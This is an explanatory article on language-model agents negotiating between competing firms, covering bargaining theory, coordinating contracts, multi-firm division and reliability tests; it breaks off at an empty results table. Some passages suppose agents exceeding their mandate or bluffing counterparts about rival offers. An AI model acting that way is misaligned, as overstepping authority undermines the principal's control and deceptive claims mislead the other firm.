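# Trustworthy AI Agents in Negotiations Between Competing Firms in Supply Networks

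## Firms that trade and compete, and the agents that negotiate for them

In automated negotiation between firms, computer programs settle the terms of a trade, such as price, quantity and delivery date, for the buyer, the seller or both. Researchers have worked on it since the early 1990s, but for most of that time companies made little use of it. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, have begun to change this. Liang and Xu note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) that Walmart uses such programs to agree small contracts with thousands of suppliers. The firms on the two sides need each other's business but also compete, sometimes in more than one way at once. A firm that uses a program to bargain has to decide how far to trust the program, the other firm and the resulting contract.

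### Trading partners as rivals

*Negotiation among autonomous computational agents* (Lopes, Wooldridge and Novais, 2009) defines a supply chain as a network of facilities that buys raw materials, turns them into intermediate and finished goods, and delivers these to customers. One company may own all the facilities. If several companies own them, goods, information and money flow between the owners, as *On Implementing Autonomous Supply Chains* (Xu, Mak and colleagues, 2023) describes. "Supply network" is often the better name, since a memory chip maker sells to many phone makers and a large phone maker buys from more than one chip maker.

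Firms in a supply network must constantly agree on order sizes, delivery dates and shares of scarce capacity. *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues, 2024) describes them as self-interested, with different beliefs and goals but a shared interest in reaching some agreement. A known consequence of failing to agree is the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass up the chain from shop to factory. Lopes and colleagues call negotiations between such firms mixed-motive, because the parties' interests partly coincide and partly conflict.

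The plainest conflict is over how to split the gains from a deal. Apple has long used its size to press suppliers for lower prices, and it preferred short contracts that let it reopen the terms. In 2026 the building of AI data centers caused a shortage of memory chips, which weakened Apple's position. In September, *Apple reportedly accepts Samsung's 1Q27 memory hike* (Li, 2026) described Apple as accepting sharply higher prices from Samsung for early 2027, days after it had limited the price increase of the iPhone 18 Pro to $100. Apple was prepared to bear part of the cost itself. Two months later, *Apple seeks to lock in memory supply* (Jie, 2026) reported that the companies were in the final stages of talks on a supply agreement of four to five years, which would guarantee minimum volumes and let prices follow the market. For a fixed quantity of chips, a higher price only moves money from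 Apple to Samsung, but a volume guarantee may be worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller.

Apple also competes for the same factories with other buyers, such as Amazon and Google, which need memory for their data centers. Every long contract one customer signs leaves less capacity for the rest. In July, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* that Samsung had signed with five large data-center customers and was close to terms with five more. By October, Jie writes, Samsung had ten long-term agreements and was negotiating another ten, while its rival SK hynix had committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to 14 customers. Each buyer's bargaining position therefore depends on other buyers' contracts, which it cannot see.

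Finally, a supplier may sell in its customer's own market. Samsung, for example, makes both memory and phones. Samsung and Apple together had 45% of smartphone shipments in the third quarter of 2026, according to Omdia estimates reported in Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments shrink 20% in Q3/2026 as memory crisis reshapes competition*. A phone maker that orders memory from Samsung therefore gives a competitor some indication of how many phones it plans to make. Economists have studied a similar situation called "supplier encroachment", in which a wholesale supplier starts to sell directly to the public. *The Bright Side of Supplier Encroachment* (Arya, Mittendorf and Sappington, 2007) shows with a mathematical model that the retailer can gain when this happens, because the supplier still earns money on what the retailer sells and lowers the wholesale price to avoid reducing those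 sales too much. Competition in the final market does not by itself rule out terms that both firms prefer.

### Software agents before and after language models

In computer science, an agent is a program that pursues goals on someone's behalf. It takes in information about its surroundings, decides what to do, and communicates with other agents or with people. *Will bots take over the supply chain?* (Xu, Mak and Brintrup, 2021) reviewed 132 studies of such agents in supply chains, the earliest from 1993. In TRACONET, a system from that year, the dispatch centers of different companies cooperated automatically in routing vehicles. One agent announced a task, others bid for it, and an agent that later broke its commitment paid a penalty. A 2011 proposal would attach sensors to aircraft parts so that when a part showed wear, an agent could find a replacement and negotiate for it with suppliers'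 agents. In 2009, Lopes and colleagues still wrote of an "industrial trend" toward supply chains run by agents.

Little of this reached ordinary business. Xu and colleagues cite a 2005 assessment by Mařík and McFarlane, who blamed the cost of installing agents, engineers' preference for central control, the lack of standards for exchanging knowledge between companies, and worries about trust and security. Much of the cost came from custom engineering. Most research groups designed their own system for their own case, and they had no common test problems or measures of success, so work on a refinery was little help to someone building a system for the fashion trade.

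Incompatible systems made matters worse. Companies keep their orders, stock and accounts in enterprise resource planning systems, large software packages that differ from firm to firm. A design from 2002 translated each order into a shared format and then into the receiving company's format, but a change to either company's software could break the link. The agents also usually exchanged messages in a fixed sequence, which made it hard to add a new product or trading partner. In their later paper on implementation, Xu and colleagues add that developers tested most proposed uses on simulation platforms that fitted poorly with the older systems companies run.

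Some large companies adopted agents for narrower tasks. The software maker SAP demonstrated agents that estimate the chance of running out of stock and signal for restocking when that chance passes a threshold, and Procter & Gamble deployed agents in its planning through its SAP system. But restocking by threshold involves no bargaining. Agents can negotiate between companies only if both sides take part, and Jannelli and colleagues point out that small firms could not afford the specialists or the data. The obstacles they list also include distrust of automation and the difficulty of explaining or tracing an agent's decisions.

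Language models removed much of the engineering work. They come already trained, a company can use them over the internet without hosting anything, and its staff can instruct them in ordinary sentences. They can also negotiate in ordinary sentences, so the same program can deal with another program or with a salesperson, which matters because many suppliers have no agent of their own. A newer AI agent of this kind is a language model with instructions, a record of the conversation, and access to tools such as a calculator or a stock database, so that it can take a series of steps without a person prompting each one.

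Language models are harder to trust than older agents because an engineer could read an older agent's rules, but nobody can work out a language model's next offer by reading its program. Some developers respond by giving the model less to decide. In the system of *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), a fixed strategy program computes every number, and the language model, if one is used at all, only writes the messages. Other designs let the model choose both the offers and the words, which allows it to handle proposals its designers did not foresee but can also lead to unforeseen mistakes.

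### Two firms and the terms of a bargain

A simple pair of imaginary firms makes the vocabulary easier to define. A supplier makes a product at a cost of 20 per unit. A retailer sells it to the public, and the more it puts on sale, the lower the price it can get: with q units the price is 100 − q. Thirty units sell at 70 each, fifty units at 50 each. The firms negotiate over the quantity q and a total payment T from the retailer to the supplier, and their profits are:

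Retailer's profit = q(100 − q) − T

Supplier's profit = T − 20q

A firm that sends an agent to negotiate is that agent's principal. The firm on the other side, or its agent, is the counterpart. A firm's walk-away value is what it gets if the talks fail. Negotiation textbooks also call this the reservation value or BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". In the basic version of the example, the supplier has no other customer and the retailer has no other product, so both walk-away values are zero.

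The surplus is the total gain from an agreement above the sum of the walk-away values. Suppose the firms trade 30 units. The retailer takes in 30 × 70 = 2,100 from shoppers and the supplier spends 30 × 20 = 600, which leaves a surplus of 1,500. The payment T passes from one firm to the other, so it affects only how they divide the surplus. Any payment between 600 and 2,100 leaves neither firm worse off than no deal. If the supplier could instead earn 300 by selling the same goods elsewhere, its walk-away value would be 300, the surplus would fall to 1,200, and the lowest payment it could sensibly accept would rise to 900.

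Private information is whatever one party knows and the other does not. Here the supplier knows its cost and the retailer knows its demand, and each has a reason to misstate what it knows. If the supplier claims a unit cost of 35, its break-even payment for 30 units appears to be 1,050, when it is actually 600. Liang and Xu's experiments used the same kind of bargain, over a quantity and a payment, in which the buyer knows more about demand than the seller.

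### From mandate to signed order

A negotiation by agent begins inside the firm, where the principal gives the agent a mandate consisting of its goals, limits and authority. For a language model, this largely means writing instructions, and Liang and Xu remark that "the prompt serves as the agent's mandate". Suppose the retailer wants 30 units. Its purchasing manager tells the agent to aim for a payment of 1,000 and delivery within four weeks, to refuse anything above 1,600, to keep that limit secret, and to ask before changing the delivery date. The supplier tells its own agent to refuse anything below 800 and, because the factory is busy, to try for delivery in six weeks.

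A useful mandate also ranks the issues. Lopes and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute between the sales and logistics directors of a clothing company. Sales has orders for 10,000 and 5,000 suits, and logistics insists on four months for the work. Sales cares most about the larger order and would wait up to five weeks for it. It would accept 4,000 suits in six weeks for the smaller order, and logistics would rather make as few of those as possible. They can therefore agree on 10,000 suits in four weeks and 4,000 in six. In this kind of trade, called logrolling, each side concedes on issues that matter little to it and a lot to the other, which an agent could not have done here if it knew only its opening demands.

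Lopes and colleagues divide most negotiations into initiation, problem-solving and resolution phases. In the example, the two agents first agree to discuss 30 units, a payment and a date. The retailer's agent then offers 900 for delivery in four weeks, and the supplier's agent asks for 1,500 in six. After another exchange, the supplier's agent offers 1,400 for four weeks or 1,250 for six. The retailer's agent has no authority over the date, so it asks the manager, who accepts the delay for a lower price. The agents settle on 1,200 and six weeks. The retailer will make 900 and the supplier 600.

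Before either company signs, an ordinary program can check the payment against the limits and recompute the profit. Liang and Xu list approval rules, databases for verifying costs, procedures for escalating difficult cases and human sign-off among the safeguards around commercial systems. They left these out of their experiments to observe how the models bargain without them. Once both firms have approved the terms, the retailer's system issues a purchase order, and the supplier has six weeks to deliver.

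### What it means to trust the arrangement

The retailer's manager may wonder whether the agent serves the retailer's interests. The agent might agree to a payment of 1,550 when the supplier would have taken 1,000, reveal the limit of 1,600, or misread a decimal point and agree to a payment above 2,100, which would lose the retailer money. A firm can check much of this alone by running the agent through practice negotiations and comparing the results with the mandate.

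The supplier is concerned instead with whether it can rely on what the retailer's agent says. The agent might say that another manufacturer has offered the same goods for 950. The supplier cannot see that offer, and the agent's loyalty to the retailer doesn't make the claim more believable, since a loyal agent may bluff to help the retailer. Better performance in the retailer's practice negotiations could even make the agent's statements less reliable to the supplier. The supplier needs evidence about the claim, or some reason why the retailer would lose more than it gained if its agent lied.

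Even competent and truthful agents cannot ensure that their firms will keep the agreement. In the fifth week another shop may offer the supplier 2,000 for the 30 units. The supplier's agent told the truth during the negotiation, but the supplier now has a financial incentive of 800 to deliver late or not at all. The memory contracts raise the same difficulty over five years instead of six weeks, and prices may move a long way in either direction during that time. Whether a firm performs depends on penalties, courts and how much it values the next order. It can also depend on the agent's mandate, because a company whose agent exceeded its authority can use that as an argument for refusing to honor the deal.

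## What an agreement must satisfy to benefit every firm

An agreement benefits every firm if each does at least as well as its walk-away value and some do better. Economists usually study this condition together with three others, because firms that meet it may still leave money unclaimed, mislead each other, or need somebody else to pay for the deal. The full list is:

- No firm falls below its walk-away value. Economists call this individual rationality.
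- The agreement is efficient, meaning that it captures all the available surplus.
- The rules of the negotiation are incentive compatible, so each firm does best by reporting its costs, demand or capacity truthfully.
- The firms need no outside subsidy. Everything the supplier receives comes from the retailer.

A firm signs before it knows how the season will turn out, so it can only compare expected profits. If a retailer buys stock on sensible terms and then loses money in a bad season, the contract was still individually rational when it signed. Cachon (2003), in *Supply Chain Coordination with Contracts*, mentions a model by Webster and Weng with a stricter test, in which neither firm may do worse than under a default contract at any level of demand.

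The standards agents use to exchange messages do not enforce any of these conditions. Google announced one such standard, Agent2Agent, in 2025, and more than 150 organizations had adopted it by 2026. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point out that Agent2Agent governs how agents find each other and pass on tasks, but not whether the resulting deal is efficient or even profitable for both sides. They also tested two language models in 30 auctions each, under incentive compatible rules, which make truthful bidding the best policy whatever the other bidders do. One model bid its exact valuation every time, while the other was usually close but exact in only 3.3% of trials. The item still went to the right bidder in every auction, but incentive compatible rules evidently do not guarantee that agents bid truthfully.

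### Why separate pricing wastes surplus

In the example of the supplier and the retailer, a unit costs 20 to make and q units sell at 100 − q each. Suppose the firms trade in the ordinary way, with the supplier naming a wholesale price w per unit and the retailer deciding how many to buy. The retailer's profit is q(100 − q) − wq, which is greatest when q = (100 − w)/2. The supplier can work this out in advance, so it sets w at 60, which maximizes its own profit of (w − 20)(100 − w)/2. The retailer then buys 20 units and sells them at 80 each. The supplier earns 20 × 40 = 800 and the retailer earns 20 × 20 = 400.

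If the firms planned together, they would choose the quantity q that maximizes their total profit, q(100 − q) − 20q. That quantity is 40 units, which sell for 60 each. They bring in 2,400 and cost 800 to produce. This leaves the firms 1,600 to share, compared with 1,200 under separate pricing.

Economists call the loss double marginalization, because each firm adds its own margin to the price. When the retailer has 20 units, one more would bring in about 60 in extra revenue and cost only 20 to make. But the retailer would have to pay 60 for it, so it has no reason to buy. *Supply Chain Coordination with Revenue-Sharing Contracts* (Cachon and Lariviere, 2005) shows that whenever the revenue from each additional unit falls along a straight line, as in the example, the supplier's best wholesale price leads to half the ideal quantity and three quarters of the possible profit, and the supplier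 takes two thirds of that profit. If revenue per additional unit drops steeply at first and then levels off, the loss can be greater.

Suppose the firms will price separately if they cannot agree on a joint plan. Their walk-away values are then 800 for the supplier and 400 for the retailer, and the surplus from agreeing is 400. For the 40 units, the supplier needs a payment T of at least 1,600 to cover its production cost of 800 and still earn 800. The retailer can pay at most 2,000 and still earn 400. Any payment in this range leaves neither firm worse off, and a payment of 1,800 gives each firm 200 more than it would earn without an agreement. Shoppers also gain because the shelf price falls from 80 to 60, though some other agreements benefit the parties at outsiders' expense.

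The contract has to fix the quantity at 40 units or give the retailer a reason to buy that many, because a lower unit price alone would not be enough. A payment of 1,800 for 40 units comes to 45 per unit, but a retailer free to buy any number at that price would stop at 27 or 28.

### Contracts that align incentives

Firms often prefer to leave the quantity open, because the retailer learns more about demand as the season approaches. They then need terms that lead the retailer to choose the quantity that is best for the two firms together. Cachon defines a contract as coordinating a supply chain if no firm can gain by departing on its own from the actions that maximize total profit. Some coordinating contracts also let the firms divide the profit in any proportion. If such a contract is available and costs nothing extra to run, the firms can replace any wasteful contract with one that makes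 at least one of them better off and neither worse off.

A side payment is the most direct method. The supplier sells at its cost of 20, and the retailer pays a fixed fee for the right to buy. This is called a two-part tariff. Since the retailer now pays only what a unit costs to supply, it orders 40. Any fee between 800 and 1,200 benefits both firms, and 1,000 divides the gain equally. However, a supplier that sells at cost earns nothing from the goods, so once it has the fee, it loses little by delivering late or sending too few units.

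Under revenue sharing, the retailer pays a low price per unit and hands over a percentage of its takings. Let φ be the fraction the retailer keeps, and set the wholesale price at 20φ. Then:

Retailer's profit = φ × q(100 − q) − 20φ × q = φ × (total profit)

The retailer receives a fixed fraction φ of the total profit and the supplier receives the rest, so both earn most when the total is greatest, at 40 units. Both firms benefit if φ lies between 1/4 and 1/2. At φ = 3/8, the supplier charges 7.50 per unit, well below its cost, and takes 62.5% of the retailer's revenue. The supplier then earns 1,000 and the retailer 600, as they would with a payment of 1,800.

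The video rental chain Blockbuster adopted revenue sharing in 1998. Until then, Cachon and Lariviere report, it paid about $65 for a tape that rented for about $3, so a tape had to be rented 22 times to make money. Few tapes stayed popular that long, and customers complained that new films were never in stock. Under revenue sharing, the studios cut the price to $8 in return for a share of the rental income. If Blockbuster kept half of that income, a tape made money after six rentals. Blockbuster's market share rose from 24% in 1997 to 40% in 2002, though other things may have contributed. Mortimer estimated that revenue sharing raised the whole industry's profit by 7%.

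Under a buy-back contract, the supplier refunds the retailer for unsold stock. Suppose the shelf price is fixed at 60 and nobody knows how many units shoppers will want. Each additional unit earns the two firms together 40 if it sells and loses them 20 if it doesn't. If the supplier charges 45 and refunds 37.50 for each unsold unit, the retailer gains 15 on a sale and loses 7.50 otherwise. The ratio of gain to loss is the same, so the retailer orders the same quantity as a single company would. Without the refund, it would risk 45 to gain 15 and order far fewer. Cachon and Lariviere prove that, with a fixed shelf price, for every coordinating revenue-sharing contract there is a buy-back contract that gives each firm the same profit however many units sell. This equivalence fails if the retailer also chooses the shelf price. Buy-backs with fixed terms then coordinate the firms only if the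 supplier earns nothing.

| Contract | Terms that give the supplier 1,000 and the retailer 600 if all 40 units sell at 60 | Who bears the risk of weak sales | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 40 units for 1,800 | Retailer | The quantity cannot respond to news about demand |
| Two-part tariff | 20 per unit and a fee of 1,000 | Retailer | A single fee cannot suit retailers of different sizes |
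| Revenue sharing | 7.50 per unit and 62.5% of takings | Both | The supplier must verify the takings |
| Buy-back | 45 per unit, with 37.50 back for each unsold unit | Both | Fails if the retailer sets the shelf price |

Plain wholesale prices remain common despite the waste. Cachon and Lariviere attribute this partly to the expense of monitoring a retailer's revenue, which can exceed the gain from better coordination. Revenue sharing also weakens a retailer's reason to promote the product. If spending 100 on advertising would bring in another 200 from stock already on the shelves, a retailer that keeps 37.5% would collect only 75, so it does not advertise. If several retailers compete, the supplier may need to give each one different terms, which the law does not always allow. Some small video shops felt that revenue sharing had put them at a disadvantage to Blockbuster.

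### How two firms might divide the gain

Coordination determines how much there is to share, but any payment from 1,600 to 2,000 is compatible with it. The best-known proposal for choosing one comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their walk-away values. In the example this means maximizing:

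(supplier's profit − 800) × (retailer's profit − 400) = (T − 1,600)(2,000 − T)

The product is greatest at T = 1,800, where each firm gains 200. Nash derived the formula from a few requirements. The bargainers do not settle for one agreement if another is better for both. If their positions are identical, they gain equally. If they would choose an agreement from a set, they also choose it from any subset that contains it.

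The equal division depends on measuring gains in money and on Nash's assumption that the parties are "equal in bargaining skill" and know each other's preferences. Nash's formula uses utility, a measure of how much each party values an outcome, and a cautious firm may value its first 100 of profit much more than its fourth 100. If the retailer valued a gain of x at the square root of x while the supplier valued every unit of money equally, the formula would give the retailer 133 of the 400 and the supplier 267. Few people would call that split fair just because the retailer was more afraid of losing the deal.

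The requirement about smaller sets has also drawn objections. Suppose the retailer's bank forbids it to pay more than 1,900. The firms could still agree on 1,800, so Nash's solution does not change. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) starts from different requirements, and its solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The bank's rule lowers the supplier's greatest possible gain to 300, while the retailer's remains 400. This solution would therefore divide the surplus between supplier and retailer in the ratio 3 to 4, with a payment of about 1,771. The disagreement is over whether ruling out agreements the firms would not have chosen should change the one they choose.

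Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, took another route and modeled the offers themselves. Two parties take turns to propose a division of a fixed sum, and each refusal delays the agreement by one round. Party 1 values money received a round later at a fraction δ₁ of its present worth, and party 2 at a fraction δ₂. A proposer should offer just enough that the other party gains nothing by refusing and making the next proposal itself. If x is party 1's share when it proposes and y is party 2's share when it proposes, then:

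1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x

Solving these gives the share of the party that proposes first:

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

Suppose the retailer makes the first offer over the surplus of 400. If both fractions are 0.9, the retailer gets about 211 and the supplier 189. If the supplier is less patient, with a fraction of 0.8, the retailer gets about 286. The parties settle at once because each can foresee what further haggling would bring. Rubinstein also studied the case where each party instead pays a fixed cost per round. If the first proposer's cost is even slightly lower than the other party's, the first proposer takes the whole sum.

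Fairness plays no part in this model. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed that its outcome still approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, whether that pressure comes from impatience or from the risk that talks break down. For equally patient parties who exchange offers quickly, this means an equal split. Liang and Xu measured language models against the equilibrium of a similar game.

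Walk-away values need more care than the formulas suggest, because it matters whether firms earn them during the talks or only after breaking off. If the supplier and retailer keep trading at the old wholesale price while they talk, earning 800 and 400 per season, equally patient firms settle on a payment near 1,800. If they instead earn nothing while they talk, and could get 800 and 400 from other partners after breaking off, equally patient firms divide the full 1,600 into 800 each, since neither could do better elsewhere. The payment is then 1,600, and the retailer takes the entire gain. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argue that an outside offer matters only if a party would take it. In their experiment, this predicted the outcomes well compared with the usual practice of putting outside offers into Nash's formula.

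Firms that keep trading during talks can also make waiting worse for each other, for example by ordering less. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* shows that in such cases even fully rational and fully informed parties may delay agreement and waste surplus. As Cachon notes, a firm seldom knows its outside opportunities with certainty, and they may depend on the relationship it is negotiating.

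### Private information limits what any agreement can achieve

So far each firm has known the other's costs and demand. When each has private information, the four conditions usually conflict. Suppose a supplier can make one item at a cost c that only the supplier knows, and the item has a value v to a buyer that only the buyer knows. Each firm considers the other's number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Trade is worthwhile whenever v exceeds c. If they always traded then, their average combined gain would be 1/6, counting cases without trade as zero.

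A buyer and a supplier might report their value and cost to a neutral program that orders a trade whenever the reported value exceeds the reported cost, at the price halfway between. A buyer whose true value is 0.8, and who expects an honest report from the supplier, gains by reporting 0.7. It pays 0.05 less whenever a trade still takes place, which is 70% of the time. It loses the trades in which the cost is between 0.7 and 0.8, but these happen only 10% of the time and would have earned it 0.025 on average. The supplier has a similar reason to exaggerate its cost, because a small lie improves the price of every remaining trade and loses only trades that were barely profitable.

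The program could remove the temptation by setting each party's price independently of that party's own report. The buyer would pay the supplier's cost, and the supplier would receive the buyer's value. Each would then collect the whole gain from the trade and would want to report honestly. But with a value of 0.8 and a cost of 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3 and the supplier receives 0.8, so somebody else must provide the other 0.5. As the textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains, making both parties honest requires giving them, in total, twice the gain that the trade produces. The average shortfall is 1/6, which equals the average gain from trade.

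Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can meet all four conditions if the possible costs and values spread continuously over overlapping ranges. Their proof covers every form of bargaining, including long conversations. It relies on the revelation principle, which says that a program could collect the parties' numbers and do whatever they would have done in a given negotiation, so it is enough to study programs that receive honest reports. AI agents therefore cannot overcome the limit by negotiating more skillfully.

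Myerson and Satterthwaite also found the best procedure without a subsidy when the supplier's cost c and the buyer's value v are both uniform between 0 and 1. The parties trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. This happens in 9/32 of cases, with an average gain of 1/2, so the average gain over all cases is 9/64, or about 84% of the 1/6 possible if every worthwhile trade took place. A simple game can achieve this result. Each party submits a sealed price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson calculated, the supplier asks for (2/3)c + 1/4 and the buyer offers (2/3)v + 1/12. If the cost is 0.4 and the value is 0.6, the supplier asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade even though both could gain.

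Other procedures sacrifice something different:

| Procedure | Average gain from trade | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Trade at a fixed price of 1/2 if both agree | 1/8 | A quarter of the surplus |
| Sealed prices, trade at the midpoint | 9/64 | About 16% of the surplus, and truthful offers |
| Buyer pays the cost, supplier receives the value | 1/6 | An outsider must pay 1/6 on average |
| Payments based on the expected effect of each report | 1/6 | Some firms expect to lose by taking part |

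D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet designed the payments described in the last row. Under one version, a buyer that values the item at 0 and a supplier whose cost is 1 would each expect to lose 1/12, although neither could ever trade. They would refuse to take part if they already knew their own value or cost. A firm that signed before learning its value or cost could still expect to gain, which is one argument for framework contracts that set the rules for later orders.

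The theorem does not apply if every possible value exceeds every possible cost, because a fixed price between them wastes nothing. If only one party has private information, the firms can avoid waste by giving that party the whole surplus, although the other may object. The textbook chapter adds that the loss per trader shrinks toward zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, and that McAfee showed efficient trade may be possible when the parties can vary the quantity. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, reach a similar conclusion for parties that are sufficiently averse to risk. Real negotiations often cover several items together, and Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, still starts from the 1983 theorem for that case. The theorem also assumes that a firm cannot prove its costs, so evidence that a counterpart can check may achieve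 more than skillful bargaining.

### Agreements among three or more firms

With three firms, even a model as precise as Rubinstein's may not predict a single division. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a version by Shaked in which three players take turns proposing how to split a sum. If the players are patient enough, any split can be an equilibrium. Economists therefore often leave out the sequence of offers and look at what each group of firms could achieve without the rest.

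Suppose a supplier has one block of spare capacity, which only one retailer can use. Retailer A could make a profit of 300 with it and retailer B could make 240, before paying the supplier. The supplier and A can therefore create 300 together, the supplier and B can create 240, and all three together can create only 300. The supplier creates nothing alone, and the retailers create nothing without the supplier.

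The core is the set of ways to divide the gains that no group of firms could improve on by leaving and dealing among themselves. In the core, A gets the capacity and pays between 240 and 300. If A offered 200, B could offer 220, and both B and the supplier would be better off. B gets nothing in the core, but its presence raises the lowest price A can pay from 0 to 240. Buyers of memory chips affect one another's prices in the same way.

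The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, pays each firm according to what it contributes. Imagine that the firms join the agreement one at a time and that each receives the value it adds on arrival. Since the order is arbitrary, take the average over all six orders:

| Order of joining | Supplier adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier, A, B | 0 | 300 | 0 |
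| Supplier, B, A | 0 | 60 | 240 |
| A, supplier, B | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, supplier | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| B, supplier, A | 240 | 60 | 0 |
| B, A, supplier | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 190 | 70 | 40 |

B receives 40 for the competition it provides, even though it never uses the capacity. This division is unstable, though it may seem fair to B, because the supplier and A together receive 260 and could share 300 by leaving B out.

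In some cases, every division of the savings is unstable. Suppose three firms can save 150 by sharing delivery trucks, while any two of them could save 120 without the third. However they divide the 150, some pair receives a total of 100 or less and would do better without the third firm, so the core is empty. Equal shares of 50 would give every firm more than its walk-away value of zero, but any two firms could still gain by leaving together. For three or more firms, then, comparing each firm's profit with its own walk-away value does not show whether the agreement will last.

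Bargaining results can also depend heavily on who can talk to whom and when, as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein warn. They compare a seller who announces a price to two buyers at once with one who telephones them separately and can hang up on either. A company that runs a platform for negotiating agents sets these communication rules for all its users.

### Mutual benefit and a fair split

A payment of 1,601 for the 40 units meets the condition for mutual benefit, since the supplier gains 1 and the retailer gains 399. Many people would hesitate to say this benefits both firms, and one might want to also require a fair split.

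Reasonable ideas of fairness lead to different payments. Equal gains require a payment of 1,800, and growing each firm's profit by the same percentage requires about 1,867. Equal profits require 1,600, which leaves the supplier no better off than before. Bargaining theory does not settle which payment is fair, and Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein write that it has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement would be. A company can program an agent to refuse anything below its walk-away value without choosing among these ideas of fairness. An agent that insisted on its owner's idea of fairness might turn down deals that would have helped both firms.

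Even so, a division that leaves each firm with a substantial gain is more likely than a very lopsided one to survive changes in cost and to keep both firms careful. At 1,601, a three-cent increase in the cost of each unit makes the deal a loss for the supplier. Cachon and Lariviere observe that a retailer with a tiny share of the profit also has little reason to order the right amount. If it orders 30 units instead of 40, total profit falls by 100. The retailer loses 37.50 if its share is 37.5%, but only 1 if its share is 1%.

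A more serious weakness is that a firm's walk-away value can fall after it has spent money on the deal. Suppose the supplier has spent 800 making 40 units with the retailer's name on them, and no one else will buy them. The retailer now refuses to pay the agreed 1,800 and offers 100. The supplier loses 800 if it walks away and 700 if it accepts, so the offer counts as beneficial compared with its new walk-away value. Economists call this a hold-up. Even Nash's formula gives the supplier little protection. If both firms would otherwise get nothing further, the formula divides the retailer's takings of 2,400 equally, which leaves the supplier with a profit of 400, compared with 800 under separate pricing.

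A firm can also deliberately worsen its counterpart's position. Nash later studied bargainers who commit themselves in advance to what they will do if the talks fail. If the retailer could credibly threaten, at no cost to itself, to reduce the supplier's walk-away value from 800 to 600, the solution would move from 1,800 to 1,700, and the retailer would gain 100 without carrying out the threat.

For these reasons, the comparison should use what each firm could have earned before it committed money to the relationship, and should leave out any harm the counterpart threatens to cause. The offer of 100 fails this standard because the supplier could have declined to make the goods and lost nothing. A hard bargain can still meet it. Apple, for example, could be better off with a high-priced memory contract than with too few chips for its phones.

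## Whether agents carry out their firm's instructions reliably

A retailer that tells its agent to pay no more than 2,000 for 40 units needs to know how often the agent will obey. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability means little unless it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which the system will run, and evidence from those conditions. A firm can define failure for a negotiating agent through four properties that it can measure:

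- The agent stays within its authority. The firm counts agreements the agent had no permission to make, including any that needed approval first.
- The agent refuses loss-making deals. Practice negotiations should include some in which no acceptable deal exists and the agent ought to leave.
- The agent closes worthwhile deals without costly delay. The firm compares the surplus captured and the rounds taken with the best achievable result.
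- The agent behaves consistently. The firm repeats the same negotiation, rewords the instructions without changing their meaning, and compares the results.

Success on one measure can hide failure on another. For example, an agent that accepts every offer closes every worthwhile deal, and one that refuses every offer never makes a loss. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores negotiations in which a deal is possible separately from those in which none is. It also splits the surplus an agent captures into the proportion of worthwhile deals it closes and its average share of the surplus in those deals. An agent that closes 90% of deals and takes half the surplus in each captures 45% overall, as does one that closes half the deals and takes 90%, but a factory that will stop without parts would much prefer the first agent.

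*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency by running each task several times and computing (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half of them fail. A success rate of 90% gives 0.64. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate.

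### A bargaining experiment with nine models

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models, using three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Their main results come from 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained against a copy of itself.

The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer sells it to the public for $60. Demand averages either 80 or 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10. The buyer knows which average applies, while the seller considers them equally likely. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. One more unit earns the two firms $30 if it sells and loses them $30 if it doesn't, so the best order equals average demand, which gives an even chance of selling out. The firms then have an expected profit to divide of about $2,161 when demand averages 80 units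 and $961 when it averages 40.

Each agent's prompt contained the formulas for both firms' profits, an instruction not to accept a loss, and a patience figure for each side, as in Rubinstein's model. A profit agreed in the third round counts for 81% of its first-round value at a patience of 0.9, and for only 16% at 0.4. Liang and Xu tested 16 combinations of demand level, opening side and patience figures, and ran each one 15 times per model.

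The study's benchmark is a 2015 model by Feng, Lai and Lu, extended to cases where the buyer makes the first offer. Its negotiators play a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, meaning that each revises its beliefs sensibly after every offer and neither could do better by changing strategy. The table groups the language models by tier. The flagships were GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, and the baseline models were older and cheaper.

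| Negotiators | Reached agreement | Surplus captured, ignoring delay | Average rounds | Surplus captured, counting delay | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
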